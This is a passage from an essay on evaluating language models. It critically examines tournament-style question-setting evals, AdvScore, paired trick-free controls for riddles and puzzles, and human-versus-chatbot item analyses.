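In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models wrote short Python programs and predicted the output of each other's programs. The models are now old, and the strongest was Claude Sonnet 4. In each of 50 rounds, every model had three attempts to write a program that ran without error and differed enough from its own earlier ones. All six models then predicted the output of every program, including their own.

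The software ran each program to obtain the correct answer, and the setter supplied nine distractors. On each trial, the solver chose from the correct answer and three randomly drawn distractors, shown in random order. Gould and colleagues randomized the options because which ones appeared, and in what order, had a large effect on scores. They repeated the question until the estimated standard error of the solver's success rate fell below five percentage points, which takes about 100 trials if the solver is right half the time. But the formula gives an error of zero when a solver gets every answer in the first batch right or every answer wrong, so scores of 100% and 0% can rest on few trials.

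The contest gave some evidence that weak models can write questions that distinguish between stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 answered questions written only by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and Sonnet 4 came out clearly ahead. The ranking stayed much the same after both Sonnets joined and wrote questions too.

This is possible because a setter doesn't need to know the output of its own program. Haiku 3.5 couldn't answer any of its own questions correctly more than 55% of the time, but the software still supplied correct answer keys. However, the test compared only one pair of stronger models, which were a generation apart, so it doesn't show that weak setters could distinguish two models of nearly equal ability.

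The contest also seemed to show that models write questions that suit themselves. Gould and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model that wrote them scored above 55%. Of the five models with questions left, four had their largest lead over the other models on their own questions, and the fifth, Sonnet 3.5, came close.

The filter could produce this result without any setter effect. Suppose six equally able models can each answer a different, random half of 100 questions. If we keep only the 50 that one model can answer, its score rises to 100% while the others still average 50%. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to other models, for example by keeping GPT-4o's questions that Gemini could answer and measuring Gemini's lead on them. The finding is still a useful warning to benchmark builders who accept a question only if its setter can solve it.

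Setters made little use of information about their opponents. Gould and colleagues tested four models in five versions of the contest, which gave the models anything from no information about earlier rounds to every question and score. The final rankings hardly differed between versions.

Knowledge of Python's quirks could still matter. The setters' prompt included instructions to name the specific Python behaviour that their code exploited and to write questions that require predicting the code's output without running it. Gould and colleagues say that models with code execution "trivially solve" these questions. The questions therefore test how well a model can trace a program unaided, which is a legitimate skill but only one part of reasoning or programming.

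The contest's rankings correlated at 0.92 with MMLU-Pro, 0.90 with GPQA Diamond and 0.58 with Humanity's Last Exam. These figures come from five or six models. With five, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. The correlation was only 0.30 with a benchmark labelled BigBench Hard in the paper, but the accompanying citation is to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The rankings may therefore have correlated least with the benchmark closest to the contest's subject.

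### Ask-E

The Token Games rewards a setter whenever its opponent fails, even if every other model would fail too. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) rewards a setter only if exactly one of two solvers answers correctly, so a question that is too hard or too easy for both earns nothing.

The setter asks the two solvers four mathematics questions, reads short summaries of their answers, and then writes a final question. In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro set questions for a small Mistral model and the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Both solved problems on remainders, sequences and dice, but the Mistral model miscounted the eight-letter strings of A, B and C that don't contain "AB". For its final question, Gemini asked how many six-letter strings of A, B, C and D don't contain "AB". Qwen gave the correct answer, 2,911, and the Mistral model answered 2,397.

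Pratt and colleagues ran every setter ten times on each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 solvers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, separating the pair in 44.9% of sessions. When it wrote questions without probing the solvers first, the rate fell to 16.3%, and most of the questions were too easy. Setters succeeded least often when both solvers were strong, which is also the hardest case for current benchmarks.

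A question can count as a success without reliably separating the two solvers. If each solver has an independent 50% chance of answering correctly, exactly one will be right half the time. A setter could therefore beat Gemini's 44.9% with long calculations on which both solvers made random mistakes, and those questions wouldn't show which solver was better.

The results suggest that this usually didn't happen. Only the weaker solver answered correctly in 75 of Gemini's 853 successes, or 8.8%. Pratt and colleagues defined the weaker solver as the one with fewer correct answers in the same sessions. Questions that both solvers get right add equally to their totals, so the weaker solver always has fewer solo successes. With four or five successes per pair, luck alone would therefore give it about 30% of them, rather than 50%. The observed rate is still far lower, so most of the questions probably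 did reflect a real difference between the solvers.

Ask-E uses Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers instead of a checking program. Gemini answers each final question three times, and a solver is marked correct if it matches all three answers. Ask-E rejects a question if the three answers differ, which happened in at most 1% of sessions. But if Gemini makes the same mistake all three times, the question is kept, and a solver that makes that mistake too is marked correct. Replacing Gemini with Claude Opus 5 as the grader changed each setter's success rate by no more than 0.6 points, so such mistakes were either rare or shared by both graders.

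The setter also earns the same reward whether a question separates the solvers by ability or by a trick. If only one solver knows a trick, a question that uses it counts as a complete success, and probing the solvers could help a setter find such differences. Showing whether the final questions separate strong models from weak ones in general would require giving them to a larger panel of models whose ability is measured on a separate test.

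Training provides some indirect evidence that writing separating questions draws on mathematics. Pratt and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write them, without rewarding it for answering questions correctly. Its average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 57.2% on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition and from 43.9% to 44.9% on a set of 400 olympiad problems, but fell from 68.1% to 67.4% on older competition problems. Chance could explain much of these small changes. During training, the researchers gave a small reward for questions that were too easy and a small penalty for those that were too hard, partly because unclear questions tended to be classed as too hard.

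## Human answers and trick-free versions as controls

Comparing models only with each other can't reveal a trick that fools all of them. To look for one, a benchmark builder can give the questions to people, who may not share the models' weaknesses, or write a second version of each question without the trick and see whether the models answer correctly. Either control might expose the trick.

### AdvScore

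Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025) turned the first idea into a formula, AdvScore, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* They count a question as adversarial only if skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer it correctly. They fit the two-parameter model to the answers of people and models, which gives every solver an ability. θ_H is the mean ability of the people who are above the human average, and θ_M is the mean ability of the models that are above the model average. Each item's score combines three quantities:

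- The *gap* is P(θ_H) − P(θ_M), the difference between the two groups' fitted chances of success.
- The *spread* is a penalty for ambiguity. It is the average distance between each expert's fitted chance of success and the experts' mean, where experts are people more than one standard deviation above the human average.
- The *bonus* rewards discrimination. It equals 1 − exp(−I), where I is the item's Fisher information added up over all abilities.

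AdvScore = gap × (1 + bonus) / (1 + spread)

An item with a gap of 0.20, a bonus of 0.90 and a spread of 0.10 scores about 0.35. The bonus can almost double a score. The spread can't exceed 0.5, so it can lower a score by at most a third.

Sung and colleagues scored four collections of questions and claims by averaging over the items in each. They built one, AdvQA, themselves. Five trivia enthusiasts wrote 399 questions for it while watching how several small models answered, and 182 remained after editing and complaints from players. TrickMe holds quiz questions that people wrote to defeat models, and FM2 consists of true-or-false claims. Bamboogle asks general-knowledge questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the second-largest US state. The study used ten models from 2020 to 2024 and, according to its abstract, 9,347 human responses, but the paper reports 10,391 for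 Bamboogle alone, so the true total is unclear.

| Collection | AdvScore | Gap | Spread | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

By this measure, skilled models had already overtaken skilled people on FM2 and Bamboogle. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 but fell sharply as models improved. AdvQA's lead is also out of date, since the strongest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Some of AdvQA's human solvers were teams of three or four trivia experts, which probably widened the gap between people and models.

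### What the bonus and the spread measure

The bonus depends only on the size of a, not its sign. In the two-parameter model, the information at ability θ is a²P(1 − P), which is a times the slope of the item curve, aP(1 − P). Integrating the slope over all abilities gives the total change in P, which is 1 if a is positive and −1 if a is negative. The total information is therefore |a|, and the bonus is 0.86 whether a is 2 or −2.

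This could make a wrong answer key look like an excellent adversarial question. Suppose skilled people are at θ = 0, skilled models are at θ = 1, and an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and, because its key is wrong, a discrimination of −2. The fitted chances of being marked correct are 73% for people and 27% for models. The gap is 0.46, and the bonus raises the score to 0.86 before any discount.

According to the paper's appendix, the fit uses a prior that allows only positive values of a, which rules this case out. But this causes a different problem, because if every curve rises with ability, the group with the higher ability has the higher fitted chance on every item. The gaps in one fit must then all have the same sign and can differ only in size.

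One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People answered it correctly 45% of the time and models 17%, yet the question scored −0.365. Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading. A simpler explanation is that skilled models had a higher fitted ability than people on Bamboogle as a whole, so no question in it could score above zero. However, one FM2 example has a slightly positive gap even though FM2's average is negative. That doesn't fit this explanation unless the published figures come from more than one fit.

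The spread is a poor measure of ambiguity, because it uses fitted probabilities instead of the experts' actual answers. The paper's example of an ambiguous question is "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. If success on this question is unrelated to ability, its curve is flat, so every expert has about the same fitted chance of answering correctly and the spread is close to zero. The question still gets a low score, but only because a flat curve also makes the gap close to zero.

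The discount falls instead on steep items whose difficulty lies within the experts' range. If two experts have abilities of 1 and 3, an item with a = 2 and b = 2 gives them fitted chances of 12% and 88% of answering correctly. The spread is 0.38, so a perfectly clear question loses 28% of its score. The published examples fit this account, since the five Bamboogle questions with full figures rank in the same order by spread as by bonus. When the gap is negative, a larger spread raises the score towards zero instead of lowering it.

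Recording the experts' answers would measure ambiguity better. If half of them write Atlanta and half write Tbilisi, the question needs rewording, whatever its curve looks like.

### Removing the trick

A *paired control* is a version of a question with the trick removed and the wording otherwise changed as little as possible. The control for the hypothetical item D, which switched from metres to feet, would use metres throughout. A solver that fails item D but solves the control evidently knows the mathematics.

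Suppose a model tries 40 such pairs. It solves both versions of 18, only the plain version of 12, only the trick version of two, and neither version of eight. It therefore scores 50% on the trick versions and 75% on the plain ones, so the tricks account for 25 points of its 50-point failure rate on the trick versions, and something else accounts for the other 25. If the tricks made no difference, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time. This comparison doesn't require a panel, an ability scale or any human solvers.

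Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested both models and people on pairs of riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the literal answer became correct. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the days can be read literally. Nine models answered every item ten times. One hundred adults from Princeton University's participant pool answered six items each, three original and three altered.

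| Solver | Genuine riddles | Trick-free versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Across all items, people scored 65.8% and the models 67.9%, so a test that mixed the two kinds of item would have hidden the difference between people and models. In 91% of their errors on the trick-free versions, the models responded as if the item contained a trick.

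Memory explains part of this. Given the first 40% of each riddle, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. But memory can't explain all of it, because Gemini remembered as many riddles as Claude and still solved most of the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues also excluded people's answers to riddles those people already knew, but kept models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. The models' lead over people on genuine riddles therefore comes partly from comparing models' recall with people's reasoning.

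Tricks are hard to remove cleanly, as the study's scoring shows. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per item, but they found that some altered riddles still had a valid inventive answer, so the percentages above count those answers as correct. The answer key may still be too narrow for some riddles. In one altered riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish and have one each. The key requires four people, but a grandfather, father and son could also have one each, with a fish left over.

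None of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the results may overstate the problem for models that normally reason before answering. The results also depend on the riddles being famous, because the familiar wording misled these models once the original trick was removed. A newly written question has no well-known original, so its trick-free version should be a cleaner control.

### Altered puzzles without human scores

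For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. They report that the best models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, six commercial models scored from 29.5% (GPT-4o) to 59.7% (OpenAI's o3), and five small open models scored from 22.1% to 49.7%. The models often repeated the solution to the original puzzle.

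o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. Reasoning seemed to help, but the gap can't be attributed to it alone because these are different models. A stricter prompt, with instructions to read the problem twice and assume nothing unstated, raised the open models' scores by 5 to 10 points.

According to the paper's abstract, models do much worse than people on the altered puzzles, but the paper gives no human scores. Its human evaluators graded the models' answers and didn't take the test. Human scores matter here because some alterations are questionable. In one original puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is three-quarters. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the correct answer is listed as zero. One model's answer included a note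 that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Many people might also take the wording for a mistake, and giving them the puzzle would have settled whether it is fair.

Another altered puzzle asks how a dog crossed a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet. The answer is that the dog is bald, which is as much a trick as anything in the original. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wanted to test whether models work out a new answer, and a puzzle with a new trick can test that, but it can't serve as a trick-free control.

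For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions in 20 categories that were meant to be trivially easy for people. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Extended thinking added only about three points for the two models tested with and without it. Tang acknowledges that there is no formal human baseline, so it is an assumption that people find the questions easy.

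In one question, the choice is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The answer key says to sail, since the boat has to be there, but a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail. On questions about negations and exceptions, the weak GPT-4o Mini scored 73% and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored 47%. Each figure comes from only five questions, so either chance or faulty answer keys could explain why the weaker model scored higher. For three of the 100 questions, no model ever gave the keyed answer. If nearly all of a few dozen people gave the keyed answers, those three questions would be good evidence of a blind spot shared by the models. Without such answers, a reviewer should check the questions first.

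### Matching people and chatbots on ability

A raw comparison of people and models can mislead if one group is better at the subject. Testing each item for differential item functioning, with models and people as the two groups, solves this problem. In the notation used for setter effects, the log odds of success are a(θ − b) + gR, where R is now 1 for models. A negative g means models do worse on that item than equally able people. Unlike AdvScore's gap, g can be negative on one item and positive on another.

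*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared human and chatbot answers on a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, took each test 20 times. For each item, the researchers measured ability by the score on the rest of the test, then checked whether knowing if the test taker was a human or a chatbot clearly improved the prediction of how they did on that item. This was true of ten items on each test.

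On the chemistry test, the chatbots did better than equally able students on items that target common misconceptions. They answered one item on the conservation of matter correctly 98% of the time, compared with 48% for the students. The students did better on items that involved diagrams of particles or careful reading of the conditions for a gas calculation. They answered one diagram item correctly 92% of the time, compared with 48% for the chatbots. Reading diagrams may be part of what a chemistry test should measure, so a negative g doesn't by itself mean that an item is a trick.

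To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of human test-takers and ran the analysis 50 times. It never flagged an entrance-exam item. On the chemistry test, it flagged three items in more than a tenth of the runs, and all three had human item-rest correlations of 0.11 or less. The researchers therefore recommend analyzing only items with a human item-rest correlation of at least 0.2.

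This check misses a more serious problem, which is that 20 runs of one chatbot aren't 20 independent test-takers. If a chatbot's runs have a correlation of 0.5 on an item, the 120 sets of answers from the six chatbots give about as much information as 11 independent sets. A better check would replace the six chatbots with six students and count each student's answers 20 times.

A second method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, compares the groups within bands of similar scores. The researchers set it aside because it raised more false alarms. In their published lists, it also gave the opposite direction for all 20 items that the first method flagged. Noise wouldn't reverse every item, so a swapped label is more likely. The first method's directions agree with the raw scores on the chemistry test.

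Matching people and models on ability makes sense only if a test measures the same thing in both. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), a position paper, disputes that it does. It gives the example of a personality-test item about being inventive. The intended trait explains about 36% of the variation in people's answers, but models' answers may depend on other traits, or models may have no such trait. Using a statistical model that allows for several abilities partly addresses this problem. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such model, which Gor and colleagues applied in 2024 to 155 people and about 70 AI systems.

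### Can models stand in for people?

Human answers are expensive, so a builder might ask models to predict them. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, the study of English reading questions mentioned earlier, found that the best direct predictions of discrimination had a rank correlation of only 0.152 with the values from human answers. The median correlation was slightly below zero.

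Treating the models' own answers as if they came from students worked better. Item-rest correlations calculated from those answers had a rank correlation of 0.255 with the items' discrimination among real students, or 0.231 when only items at the same level of English were compared. These relationships are too weak to replace a trial with students, but they could help reviewers decide which items to check first. A reviewer who checked the fifth of the items with the lowest simulated correlations would find 41% of those that barely separated stronger students from weaker ones, about twice as many as in a random fifth.

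That signal came from differences between models, not from successful imitation of students. Telling models to answer as weak, average or strong students hardly changed their scores, which were on average only 0.56 percentage points higher for the strong student than for the weak one. The models' wrong answers matched the popularity of wrong options among students moderately well (0.315), but gave almost no indication of which wrong options attract weaker students more than stronger ones (0.086).

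Other studies also found that models don't simulate human weakness realistically. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), people and model-simulated personas rated their own computer skills. People chose the lowest rating 21% of the time, while the personas chose it 0.2% of the time. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which simulated examinees preserved the order of the items by difficulty, but the difficulty estimates were typically off by 1.90 on a scale from −2 to 2. Guessing zero for every item would have given a typical error of about 1.15 if the difficulties were spread evenly over that range.

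Another weakness of using simulated people to find tricks is that a model which misses a trick has no obvious way to predict that a person would notice it.

### When models are better than people

Human controls remain useful after models overtake people, but for narrower questions, such as whether an adversarial collection is harder in general or only harder for models. Suppose people score 40% and models 80% on ordinary questions, while people score 40% and models 35% on adversarial ones. People lead by only five points on the adversarial questions, but the models' 45-point drop, with no change for people, is strong evidence that something in those questions affects models in particular. If people had fallen to 10%, general difficulty or faulty answer keys would be more likely causes.

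Human answers can also help show whether strong models miss a question because the answer key is wrong or because the question is a trap for them. Both causes can produce the same results in a panel of models. If people who do well on the rest of the test tend to reach the keyed answer, and those who do badly don't, the key is probably right, even if every strong model rejects it. This check doesn't work when people fall for the same trap, as many would with the altered Monty Hall puzzle.

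Both comparisons need people who can answer at least some of the questions. A general sample would score close to zero on research mathematics, whether the items were sound or flawed. A few specialists can still show that a question has an answer by solving it without seeing the key, but their solutions would be too few to fit an item curve. An analyst also can't match people and models on ability if every model scores higher than the best person. Zeinfeld and colleagues dropped people whose scores lay outside the chatbots' range, and they would have had almost nobody left if the chatbots had been much stronger.

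Paired controls avoid this limit because they compare each model with itself. People, or a program where the question allows it, only need to confirm that both answer keys are correct and that the new version removes the trick without making the underlying problem easier.
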